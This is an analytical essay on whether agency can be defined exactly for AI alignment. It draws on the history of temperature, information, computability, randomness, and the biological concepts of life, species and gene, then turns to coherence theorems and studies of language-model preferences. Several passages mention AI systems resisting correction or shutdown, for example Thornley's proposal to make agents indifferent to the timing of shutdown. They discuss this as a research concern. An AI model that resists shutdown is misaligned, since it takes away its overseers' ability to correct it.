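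Carnot's theory assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill. James Joule's work persuaded Thomson that engines convert some of the heat into work, and in 1854 he gave a new definition:

T<sub>1</sub> / T<sub>2</sub> = Q<sub>1</sub> / Q<sub>2</sub>

Here Q<sub>1</sub> is the heat an ideal engine takes in at temperature T<sub>1</sub>, and Q<sub>2</sub> is the heat it gives out at T<sub>2</sub>. If it takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> could be 400 and 300 kelvin (127 and 27°C).

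Thomson's 1848 and 1854 definitions of temperature are both exact, but they disagree. Where an air thermometer reads 200 degrees, the 1848 scale gives about 180 and the 1854 scale about 200.2, according to figures in a lecture from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*. Thomson replaced the first definition because the theory behind it was wrong, not because it was inexact.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, which an ideal gas wouldn't do. From this they calculated that the air thermometer differs from absolute temperature by less than half a degree up to 300 degrees. Their calculation relied on the air thermometer they were correcting. A method from 1887 puts the corrected temperatures back into the gas law, recalibrates the thermometer and repeats until the corrections hardly matter. Chang calls this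 kind of progress epistemic iteration. The NYU notes include his comparison with scratched glasses, which he can wear to see the scratches on them.

Chang doesn't think that such progress brings us measurably closer to the truth, because we have no access to temperature apart from our instruments and theories. Isaac disagrees. He argues that when methods based on different assumptions give the same number, that number must partly reflect the world. For example, an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C. Isaac's argument is persuasive for temperature, but we can't yet apply it to agency, where the methods haven't converged.

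The comparison with temperature also makes agency look better defined than it is. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers but ranked two baths in the same order, whereas measures of goal-directedness can rank the same two systems differently. MEG, which compares behavior with chance, can rank a falling stone above a mouse that always finds the cheese, while the adaptation test ranks the mouse higher.

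### Information without meaning

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, made "information" exact in a single paper. He wanted to know how far people could compress messages and how fast they could send them over a noisy line. He began with three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. Small changes in the probabilities should make small changes in the measure. If all the options are equally likely, more options should mean more uncertainty. And splitting a choice into two stages should leave the total the same, once the later stage is weighted by how often it comes up. Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit:

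H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The formula gives 1.75 bits. The station can send the reports as 0, 10, 110 and 111, which takes 1.75 digits on average, and Shannon proved that no code that can always be decoded correctly uses fewer digits on average. He also proved that a line that flips 11 per cent of digits at random can carry half a bit per digit with as few errors as you like. The concept was fruitful because it led to theorems like these.

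Shannon's measure of information differs from what people usually mean by the word. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". If a patient is equally likely to hear that she has cancer or that she doesn't, either message carries one bit, the same as the result of a fair coin toss. A page of random letters carries more information than a page of a novel, because the novel's letters are easier to guess.

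Leaving out meaning did no harm to a telephone company, which doesn't need to know what its customers are talking about. A similar omission could be harmful in alignment, because an exact measure of how strongly a system pursues its goals might not show what those goals are. Two machines could get the same high score even if one had the goal of curing malaria and the other of spreading it.

### When rival definitions agree

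In the 1930s, logicians wanted an exact definition of "can be worked out by following rules". Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, in which you calculate by substituting one expression into another. Kurt Gödel and others used equations to define recursive functions step by step from simpler ones. Within a few years, logicians had proved that all three methods can calculate the same things.

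The agreement among the three definitions isn't conclusive evidence that they describe something real, because all three could share a mistake, as the logician Georg Kreisel later pointed out. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal until he saw Turing's, which started from what a person can do with pencil and paper. So the case for the definitions rested both on their agreement and on Turing's argument that his captured the original idea.

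If you toss a fair coin forever, every particular sequence of results has probability zero, including one that looks jumbled, so a sequence's probability can't show whether it is random. To define which sequences are random, mathematicians imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at even odds on each toss. If the sequence alternates between heads and tails, she can bet everything each time and have $1,024 after ten tosses. A sequence is random if no permitted betting strategy makes her fortune grow without limit.

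Which sequences count as random depends on which betting strategies are permitted. If a computer must be able to calculate every bet exactly, the sequences on which no strategy can win unlimited money are called computably random. The definition Per Martin-Löf gave in 1966 is stricter. In betting terms, it also permits strategies whose winnings a computer can only approximate from below. Claus Schnorr thought this permitted too many strategies and proposed a weaker standard, now called Schnorr randomness. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither statement holds in reverse.

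These differences are useful because each definition is the right one for a different theorem. An old theorem says that a curve that never goes down has a definite slope at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies proved that a point is computably random exactly when every computable curve that never goes down has a slope there. If the curves may go down as well as up, but only by a limited total amount, the points where a slope is guaranteed are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones.

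### Three explanations of the disagreement about agency

Unlike the definitions of computability, the current definitions of agency don't agree with one another. They also can't be ranked by strength, as those of randomness can. The thermostat has the maximum MEG but fails the adaptation test, while the hungry mouse in the empty maze has an MEG of 0 for cheese but would pass, so neither standard implies the other.

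One explanation for the disagreement between measures of agency is that the theory is immature. Thermometers disagreed for generations before anyone could calculate how wrong each was. A better theory of agency might let researchers calculate the error in each measure, for instance by settling which variables to include. They should then eventually be able to correct the measures so that they agree more closely.

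"Agency" may instead cover several real properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that Carnap came to this view about "confirmation". Evidence can confirm a hypothesis by making it probable, or by making it more probable than it was. A test that raises the probability of a disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms it only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these principles were about one kind and some about the other. Adapting, being predictable from a goal and searching for plans could also be separate properties, and an argument that treats them as one would make the same mistake.

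There may also be no property to find. Some chemists once thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, and tried to calculate how cold a body would be if it contained none. The NYU notes list William Irvine's answer as −900°F, Dalton's as between −4,000 and −11,000°F, and Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace's as between −600 and −14,000°C. Absolute zero exists, at about −273°C, even though caloric doesn't. Estimates can therefore disagree widely because the quantity doesn't exist or because it exists but the theory behind the estimates is wrong.

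For now, "agency" seems most likely to refer to several real properties. We can usually say why two definitions of agency disagree, whereas the caloric figures had no pattern. For example, two definitions disagree about the thermostat because it is predictable but can't learn. If this is right, premise 4 of the argument from confusion is false as written, since no single statement settles which systems are agents. Several exact statements together might still settle it.

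### Has the subject changed?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that exact replacements don't solve philosophical problems. He compared Carnap to someone who offers a physiology textbook to a friend who wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that using scientific concepts to answer questions about everyday ones is "to change the subject".

Pinder works through a case that Strawson only sketches. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, but nothing can be both warm and cold, so perhaps the plate is neither. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show who is wrong. But we still haven't learned what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth, or why it was tempting.

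Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody would say that a bacteriologist who slices specimens with a microtome is evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who defends explication, thinks this misses the point, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, while Strawson's problem is about ordinary language. Carnap also argued that many philosophical puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary words and should disappear.

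Maher's own defence is that exact concepts can teach us about vague ones. If the exact concept has matched the ordinary one in other cases, a proof about the exact concept is evidence about the ordinary one, and we can often translate the proof back into everyday terms to check whether it still holds. Pinder accepts this but notes that it requires keeping both concepts in use, so it doesn't address Strawson's complaint about replacing one with the other.

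Strawson's objection is fair if the question is whether a chess program really wants to win, but it has little force if the question is whether the program will keep playing for a win after someone changes the rules, because that doesn't depend on what "want" means. Most alignment questions are of this second kind, as was the astronomers' question when they redefined "planet" to classify bodies in space sensibly. But researchers can still change the subject by accident if they show that a system is an agent in some exact sense, then rely on a warning about agents that was only plausible in the ordinary sense. For example, a falling stone can have the maximum MEG, but it will not resist being caught.

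### Scoring MEG

MEG does well on exactness once someone has chosen the variables, but it is not fully exact because no rule governs that choice. Thermometry, by contrast, has detailed rules for placing the thermometer in the steam. MEG is also fairly simple, at least for a single decision.

The measure only partly matches ordinary goal-directedness. It separates a mouse that heads for the cheese from one that wanders at random, but the stone and the thermostat can also get the maximum score. Carnap would allow this mismatch if it made the concept more useful, as excluding whales from the fish let zoologists say more about the animals that remained. It isn't clear how including the stone is useful.

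The remaining criterion is fruitfulness, which philosophers usually think Carnap cared about most. MacDermott and colleagues' theorems about MEG are useful checks on the measure, but they don't connect it to much else. The gas laws, by contrast, connect temperature to pressure, so heating a sealed tank of gas from 300 to 400 kelvin raises its pressure by about a third.

A comparable law for MEG would predict something new from the score, such as how a system will behave in another environment or how often it will ignore a request to stop. Such a law will be hard to find if scores can change completely with the circumstances, as MEG's can. Everitt and colleagues' less elegant score for language models has come closer, since it ranked the models in roughly the same order on different tasks.

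## How biology advanced without agreed definitions of life, species and gene

Biology has advanced enormously even though biologists have never agreed on what life, a species or a gene is. If agency is more like life than like temperature, which physicists now define in one agreed way, alignment researchers may not need an exact definition of agency either.

### Mules, fire and Mars

In 1994 a panel of scientists assembled by NASA suggested that life is a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk* explains that "self-sustaining" means only that no intelligent keeper has to provide the system with food.

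Mules are the usual counterexample to defining life by Darwinian evolution. They are plainly alive but almost always sterile, so they have no descendants for natural selection to act on. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, rejects this objection and treats life as a collective phenomenon. *The essence of life* points out that fertile animals don't evolve either, because evolution changes lineages rather than individuals. The paper would therefore split the definition into one part for individuals and one for forms of life. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, had already warned that such a split needs a better justification than rescuing the definition. They also imagine early cells that fed and reproduced but couldn't copy themselves exactly enough for Darwinian evolution. We would be unlikely to call such cells lifeless if we found them.

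Other definitions have similar problems. Defining life as metabolism makes it hard to exclude fire, which takes in fuel and oxygen and gives off waste. Thermodynamic definitions tend to include crystals. Hazen (2005), in *What Is Life?*, mentions a textbook with an appendix of definitions by 48 authorities.

The choice mattered in 1976, when NASA's two Viking landers looked for microbes on Mars. Evolution would have been too slow to observe, so the landers tested for metabolism. The head of the biology team said that scientists would almost certainly have taken one experiment's result as evidence of life if they had seen nothing else. But another instrument found no organic molecules, which strongly influenced most scientists to conclude that the reaction was nonbiological chemistry. That instrument was not designed to detect life, and by 2001 researchers had worked out that it could have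 missed a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

### Water before chemistry

Cleland and Chyba compare trying to define life today to trying to define water before anyone knew about molecules. People could list water's properties, such as being wet, odourless and thirst-quenching, and argue about which were essential. But another substance might have had every property on the list, and different people would have written different lists. The argument ended when chemists had a theory of matter that let them identify water as H<sub>2</sub>O. On this view, a definition can't replace a theory, because people need the theory to know which properties matter.

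Cleland and Chyba leave open whether life has anything like a molecular formula. One obstacle to finding out is that all familiar life on Earth may be a single example, because it descends from one ancestor. In *Life without definitions*, Cleland (2012) therefore proposes a way to look for more examples without relying on a definition or theory of life. Agency is in a better position because animals, firms and software were not all copied from one ancestor, though nobody knows whether they are examples of the same thing.

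Machery (2012) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* that defining life is either impossible or pointless, depending on whose concept you want to define.

If "life" means the everyday concept, he thinks defining it is impossible, because psychologists have found almost no everyday concepts that work like definitions. For example, if people understood "murder" as "kill intentionally" plus further conditions, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but experiments found no difference. You could still define life by discarding the judgements that don't fit, but there are many ways to do this, and each gives a different definition.

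If life is a scientific concept, Machery accepts that it may be definable, but he expects each field to end up with its own definition. Researchers on the origin of life want a permissive definition that covers things simpler than any living cell. People who write self-copying computer programs and want to call them alive need a strict one, or critics will say that the programs passed an easy test. Requiring a living thing to satisfy every field's definition might leave only undisputed cases, such as cows and oak trees. Accepting anything that satisfies at least one definition just adds another definition.

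Machery's argument works well against a single definition for everyone, but "pointless" is too strong. He says he is sympathetic to letting each field use its own definition, which would be useful to that field. He also expects disagreements within a field to shrink over time, because its members are trying to explain the same things with the same tools. Alignment researchers could take some comfort from this, since they don't need a definition that also suits cell biologists and software companies.

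Most biologists can ignore the dispute over how to define life. *Why is the definition of life so elusive?* (2009) notes that a definition has an important role in research on how life began, but not in traditional biology. For instance, biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they agree on how a virus enters a cell and makes the cell copy it, which is what vaccine developers need to know.

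### Salamanders in a ring

Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that no definition of a species had satisfied all naturalists, and none has since. Under the best-known definition, which Ernst Mayr proposed in 1942, a species is a group of populations that interbreed in nature with each other but not with other groups. Under phylogenetic definitions, it is the smallest group that shares an ancestry and that you can tell apart by some inherited feature. Under ecological definitions, it is a lineage with its own niche.

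The salamander *Ensatina* lives in a ring of mountains around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but where the ends of the ring meet in the south, a blotched form and a plain one live together and hardly ever interbreed. By Mayr's test, the two forms are separate species where they meet, but the chain of interbreeding populations between them makes them one. A biologist who classifies by inherited differences could count several species in the ring.

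Mayr's interbreeding test doesn't apply to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Microbiologists usually assign two strains to the same species if their genomes are at least about 95 per cent identical. Palaeontologists can't observe whether extinct animals interbred, so they compare their fossil bones.

Evolutionary biologists can work with all these definitions because their theories are mostly about processes that don't depend on them. Suppose that a version of a gene has frequency p on an island and q on the mainland, and that a fraction m of the island's breeding animals arrive from the mainland in each generation. If nothing else is changing the frequencies, the island's next frequency is

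p′ = (1 − m) p + m q

With p = 0.2, q = 0.8 and m = 0.05, the frequency rises to 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. The formula does not depend on whether the two populations belong to one species. A biologist can measure how many animals move and breed, and predict whether the populations will diverge, without settling that question.

On Boyd's account, a species is a homeostatic property cluster, a group whose members share traits because underlying causes keep those traits together. The rival definitions of species pick out different causes of this clustering. These causes usually occur together, so the definitions agree about tigers and disagree mainly where only some of the causes are present, as in the salamanders.

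### From peas to viruses

In the 1860s Gregor Mendel crossed pea varieties that differed in only one or a few features and counted the offspring. All the first-generation plants resembled the same parent, but the other parent's feature reappeared in about a quarter of the next generation. Mendel explained this by "elements" in the plants' reproductive cells. In 1909 Wilhelm Johannsen named the unit of heredity the gene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he meant by the word only that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the organism. He deliberately left out any theory of what that something was.

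Biologists could work with such a minimal concept. Thomas Hunt Morgan found that fruit flies inherited some features together more often than chance would predict, but not always. He inferred that the genes lay in a line and sometimes swapped places with their counterparts. If so, two genes that separated in 1 per cent of offspring were closer together than two that separated in 10 per cent. Morgan and his students used this reasoning to map the fly's genes decades before anyone knew that genes were made of DNA.

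By then geneticists had come to assume more about the gene than Johannsen did. In a review of the concept's history, Portin describes the classical gene as the smallest unit not only of transmission but also of recombination (the swapping that Morgan used), mutation and function. If that was right, no swap could happen inside a gene.

Recombination between nearby mutations was hard to detect, because the closer two mutations are, the less often recombination separates them. If it happens once in 10,000 offspring, someone who examines 1,000 flies has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no cases, and may wrongly conclude that the mutations are inseparable. Seymour Benzer dealt with this problem in *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955) by using T4, a virus that infects bacteria. T4's rII mutants grow in one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* but not in a second strain, K12,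 which carries another virus in its DNA. Benzer infected the first strain with two different mutants, so that their DNA could recombine, and spread the offspring on the second. Only a virus that had combined the undamaged parts of both mutants could multiply there and leave a visible clear patch. According to a course page from Harvard University, the mutants grow over 100 million times less well on K12, so even extremely rare recombinants could be detected.

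Benzer eventually mapped about 20,000 mutants, according to his obituary, *Seymour Benzer 1921–2007*. The region had roughly 1,000 places where recombination could occur, each about the size of a single letter of DNA, so recombination did happen inside genes.

He tested function differently, by infecting K12 with two mutants at once. Both could grow if their damage was in different working units, because each virus supplied what the other lacked, but neither could grow if the damage was in the same unit. The rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B, so the region contained two units of function. The classical gene had combined units of very different sizes, which Benzer named the cistron (the unit of function), the recon (the unit of recombination) and the muton (the unit of mutation).

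The cistron became the model for the modern gene, but complex organisms don't fit it neatly. One stretch of their DNA can give rise to several proteins, and the DNA that switches it on may lie far away. A group of 25 researchers debated for two days in 2006 before agreeing that a gene is, roughly, a region of the genome that corresponds to a unit of inheritance and is associated with various functional regions. *Beyond the Gene* quotes this definition and says it is not exactly clear. In 2007 the ENCODE consortium reported on 1 per cent of the human genome and found that cells copy much of the DNA between known genes into RNA. One definition proposed in response treats all the sequences that code for a coherent set of possibly overlapping products as a single gene, and leaves out the DNA that regulates them.

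Genome annotators use a more practical rule, which *DNA methylation* quotes. A gene is a piece of DNA that contributes to an organism's traits or function. If nobody has demonstrated a function, annotators can identify a gene by its sequence, by whether it is copied into RNA, or by its resemblance to a known gene. Population geneticists still use a statistical concept based on how much offspring resemble their parents, as *Early in life effects and heredity* describes. Each group knows well enough what it means by "gene", even though the word is vague across biology as a whole.

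Geneticists also chose their organisms well. Peas, flies and viruses each had traits they could count to get clear answers to their questions. Many of the answers carried over to other species because nearly all living things share the same machinery for copying and reading genes. Alignment researchers also have simple test subjects, such as simulated mice and block-stacking language models, but they can't count on common descent to make the results carry over, and the side effects of training already vary with the training method.

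### When a sharper concept helped

Biologists have sometimes progressed by making a concept more exact. Johannsen grew self-fertilising lines of beans and selected unusually large and small seeds within each line. Within a line, the offspring of both had the same average size. He concluded that differences within a line came from the environment and that only differences between lines were inherited. Anyone who didn't distinguish these two kinds of variation would have kept selecting the biggest beans within a line without making the next generation any bigger.

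A more precise view of species once helped fight malaria. In the 1920s researchers couldn't explain why the mosquito *Anopheles maculipennis* was common in parts of Europe that had no malaria. It turned out to be several species that look almost identical as adults but lay differently patterned eggs. Only some of them regularly bite people, so health officials could then concentrate on those.

Benzer's work is probably the best example, because other discoveries depended on it. *Evolution of temperate pathogens* notes that Francis Crick and colleagues used the same viruses to show that cells read DNA in groups of three letters. Their experiment, which makes sense only if a gene has internal structure, showed that adding one or two letters to a gene usually disabled it, but adding a third could restore it.

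However, the definition and the experiment arrived at the same time. A year before Benzer's paper, the geneticist Lewis Stadler had written that nobody could yet answer questions about a gene's boundaries or smallest parts. According to Schlessinger, in *Repertoire of genetic control of gene expression in procaryotes*, Stadler hoped that "new experimental operations" would eventually answer them. If a committee had met in 1930 to define the gene more carefully, it would probably have written down the classical view. That view was precise enough to be wrong, because it implied that recombination never happens inside a gene, which Benzer could test.

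Loose concepts also cause problems that are easy to overlook. *Models of the Gene Must Inform Data-Mining Strategies in Genomics* points out that anyone who builds a genetic database must choose how to organise it, for example around individual RNA transcripts or whole families of genes. Programmers have to make this choice even if they don't know that geneticists have argued about it for a century.

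### What biologists didn't know they lacked

*We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Living things share evolution, DNA and thermodynamic limits, among other things, but they also use many different mechanisms, some of which still puzzle biologists. According to the essay, agency is similar. Fields such as economics, statistics and computer science already share powerful ideas about it, and the remaining questions are particular puzzles, such as what it means for a system to reliably let another correct it. The essay gives a confidence of about 65 per cent that "confused" is the wrong word for our general state of knowledge.

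A critic in the comments accepts that life may be the best available comparison but uses it as a counterargument. Biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal and shared many ideas, yet they lacked the concept of natural selection. Biologists in 1900 didn't know about gene regulatory networks, the systems by which genes switch one another on and off. Neither group could have named what it was missing. The critic suspects that biologists in 2026 are missing further concepts of the same importance.

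The author answers that the theory of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admits not knowing the history well enough to be sure. The author also wonders whether someone applying the same standard back then would have mistaken Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's largely wrong account of how species adapt for a well-developed theory. The critic replies that someone could have said much the same after Carl Linnaeus classified species, since biology finally had a system.

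The critic is right that a rich literature can still lack the important concepts. But the same argument applies to every science at every date, including the physics of temperature today, so we can't use it to judge how much is missing from the theory of agency or how long to wait for it. Specific failures are better evidence of missing concepts. Before Darwin, for example, biologists could see that they had no good explanation of where species came from. The comparable gap here is in alignment. The critic and the author largely agree that we lack the concepts needed to align AI, but the author thinks that saying so is more useful than saying we are confused about agency.

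The author and the critic disagree about where to look for those concepts. The author would study something narrower, such as trust between people and machines. The critic thinks this requires understanding minds in general, because a mind that can change itself may discard whatever part you studied. The author argues separately with other commenters about whether a clean theory of agents with limited computing power exists.

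Another commenter judges whether systems are agents without defining the term. When challenged to classify about 20 systems, the commenter counted a nematode worm, Amazon and a rocket steered by a feedback algorithm as agents, called a thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent", and said evolution by natural selection was not one. They would rather discuss the safety-relevant properties of particular algorithms than argue about edge cases, much as a biologist might study how a virus spreads without deciding whether it is alive.

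### Time to be wrong

Geneticists wrongly treated the gene as indivisible for about 40 years, and the misreading of the Viking instrument lasted about 25, but neither mistake led to disaster. Some alignment researchers, Yudkowsky among them, expect that people will get few chances, perhaps only one, to correct a serious mistake with an AI much more capable than they are. If so, biology's success offers little reassurance, because it came from making errors and finding them later. Biology is a much better comparison if the same errors show up first in weaker systems, where developers can notice and fix them, but the dispute about definitions can't settle whether they will.

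Having few chances isn't automatically a reason to wait for an exact definition, either. The classical definition of the gene was fairly exact and widely accepted, but it was wrong. The Viking result shows how a test can mislead people when it depends on an unexamined assumption. A safety team could make the same mistake with an exact measure of agency if it took a low score to mean that a system was harmless.

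Engineers can choose what to build, an option biologists mostly lacked. The essayist points out that programmers can write programs that they can prove correct, although no method can verify every possible program. Similarly, a developer would need to understand one safe system, not every possible mind. The critic agrees that you may not need to understand most minds, but doubts that you can design one safely without understanding minds in general rather better than we do. Another commenter thinks the task demands even more understanding, something like being able to build a working mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies its energy, from scratch.

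Developers of neural networks are free to choose, but they use little of that freedom. They choose the data, the rewards and the size of the network, and training determines the rest, so they are more like plant breeders than programmers writing a proof. Breeders improved crops for thousands of years without a concept of a gene, by growing many plants and throwing away the bad ones. This method works only if you can tell which ones are bad before they do any harm.

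## Whether strong optimization makes agency exact in the limit

Training puts neural networks under selection pressure, and some alignment researchers think that enough of this pressure would make agency exact. They accept that mice, people and today's language models are messy. But they argue that inconsistent agents waste resources, so whatever makes a system more competent should also remove its inconsistencies. Very capable systems would then come close to an ideal agent, with accurate beliefs and a single utility function. Yudkowsky has argued that a strongly optimized agent will at least look consistent to us, because the process that produced it will already have removed any mistakes we could spot.

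If this is right, premise 4 could be true of the systems people worry about most, even though it fails for mice.

### Three cheeses

The usual argument for this view is the money pump. Suppose a shopper prefers cheddar to brie, brie to gouda, and gouda to cheddar, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. She starts with cheddar. A dealer offers to swap it for gouda, then the gouda for brie, then the brie for cheddar, charging $1 each time. She accepts every offer and ends up with her original cheese and $3 less, so 20 rounds cost her $60.

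The cycle made her poorer only because she met the dealer. If nobody near her sells gouda, it costs her nothing, so no pressure will remove it.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about the ideal that this pressure supposedly leads to. It concerns preferences between gambles, and has four conditions:

- completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them
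- transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B
- independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, suppose a shopper who meets them ranks cheddar first, brie second and gouda last, and thinks brie is as good as a 70 per cent chance of cheddar and a 30 per cent chance of gouda. If cheddar has a utility of 1 and gouda 0, brie has a utility of 0.7, so she must prefer brie to a 60 per cent chance of cheddar and a 40 per cent chance of gouda.

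This theorem doesn't imply that any real agent meets its conditions, that an agent that fails one of them will lose money, or that an agent stores utilities anywhere inside it. It also doesn't restrict what can count as an outcome, so it allows goals made up to fit a stuck thermostat. To get from the theorem to a prediction about powerful AI, someone has to show that breaking each condition leaves an agent worse off. The cheese dealer example shows this for transitivity, but it is harder to show for completeness.

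### Paris or Tokyo

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility risks a needless loss. His main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences.

Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Paris at $60,000 and a job in Tokyo. If she were indifferent, an extra $1,000 would make her prefer the Paris job. But she still has no preference when the Paris job pays $61,000, so her preferences are incomplete.

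It looks as if someone could exploit her. She starts with Paris at $61,000, swaps it for Tokyo, and then swaps Tokyo for Paris at $60,000. She had no objection to either swap, but she is now $1,000 worse off. Thornley's solution is that she should never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up Paris at $61,000, she can keep Tokyo but can't accept Paris at $60,000. This rule protects her from the loss while letting her preferences stay incomplete.

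The rule requires her to remember what she turned down, which would not be hard for a computer. John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a stronger objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and argue that the members would do better by making a deal. Suppose the committee has two members, Ann and Bob, and will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One offer gives Ann 3 units of utility and takes 1 from Bob, and the other does the reverse. If they veto whatever hurts them, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once they have agreed, the committee acts on the sum of their utilities, which gives a complete ranking.

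This is a good reason to expect some pressure towards completeness, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim. A committee that refuses the deal misses an expected gain but doesn't incur a certain loss. The members also need some way to bind themselves. Thornley has a practical interest in this question because he has proposed training AI agents to lack any preference between being shut down earlier and later. His proposal would fail if capable agents always formed the missing preferences.

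### What good performance requires

Other theorems are meant to derive something about a system's structure from how well it performs. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the most famous one in 1970, under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved much less than the title states. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed set of responses a model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the response could be the same in every state. For example, a thermostat that is stuck on would count as a model of any room that constant heating kept steady.

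Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a more substantial result for environments with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either at once or eventually. A more complicated goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault.

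An agent, in their sense, is a policy that takes a goal as an input, along with the history so far. It is a bounded goal-conditioned agent, with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal of depth n or less

chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × the best chance any policy could have

If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition sets no conditions on the agent's preferences, training or internal design.

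The theorem is that anyone who has such an agent's policy can work out approximately how the environment behaves without observing it. For example, the mouse on ice goes the way it chose with probability 0.75. Suppose a much more capable mouse, which will pursue any goal it is given, can choose between two goals. Both involve returning to the same square and trying the same move 100 times. The first goal is to go the way it chose at most r times, and the second is to do so more than r times. If r is 50, the second goal is safer, and if r is 90, the first is. The best possible mouse switches to the first goal when r reaches 75, so you can infer the probability from its choices. A less competent mouse may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

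If the true probability is p, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.75, this gives the following limits.

| Failure rate (δ) | Goal depth (n) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 401 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.061 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible must still contain accurate information about its environment if its goals are long enough. When the failure rate δ is small and the goal length n is large, the error in that information shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

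Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101 could misjudge its probability by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. A competent agent could therefore have almost no information about how likely an unusual accident is. An agent that only needs its next step to succeed needs no model, because it only has to pick the best action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

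The method was also tested on agents that didn't meet the definition. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging because real systems also tend to have odd gaps in their abilities.

The result shows that a competent agent contains information about its environment, but not that it uses that information to plan. It also applies only when the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. More importantly here, it doesn't show what the agent wants, because someone else supplies the goal. The same policy will go to the cheese or avoid it, depending on which you ask for. Competent agents in the same environment must contain much the same information, because they all have to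 be right about that environment, but nothing comparable forces them to have the same goals.

### Do larger models make more consistent choices?

Theorems can't settle what training does to neural networks. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of possible events. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it preferred, in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models answered more decisively, and a single utility function predicted their answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the cheese shopper's, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. When the questions were open-ended, the largest models picked the event with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

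These results are striking, but the method favours them. The models had to choose one of the two events, so the test couldn't detect the sort of gap Thornley describes. Averaging over both orders also hides a common fault, because a model that always picks whichever event comes first will pick each event half the time and so look indifferent. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such findings can change with small details of the method, including whether a model may answer that it has no preference. Models may also answer consistently because they have learned what people usually say about such events. The 60 per cent figure is more relevant to agency, and much less impressive than the figure for cycles.

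*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports something closer to the opposite trend. It tests an idea that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The study gives models the same tasks repeatedly and splits their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the right answer to a question is B, a model that always answers C has a bias, while one that answers A, C and D on different attempts has variance. The study defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In an artificial task, in which networks learned to imitate an optimizer, variance's share of the error rose as the networks grew.

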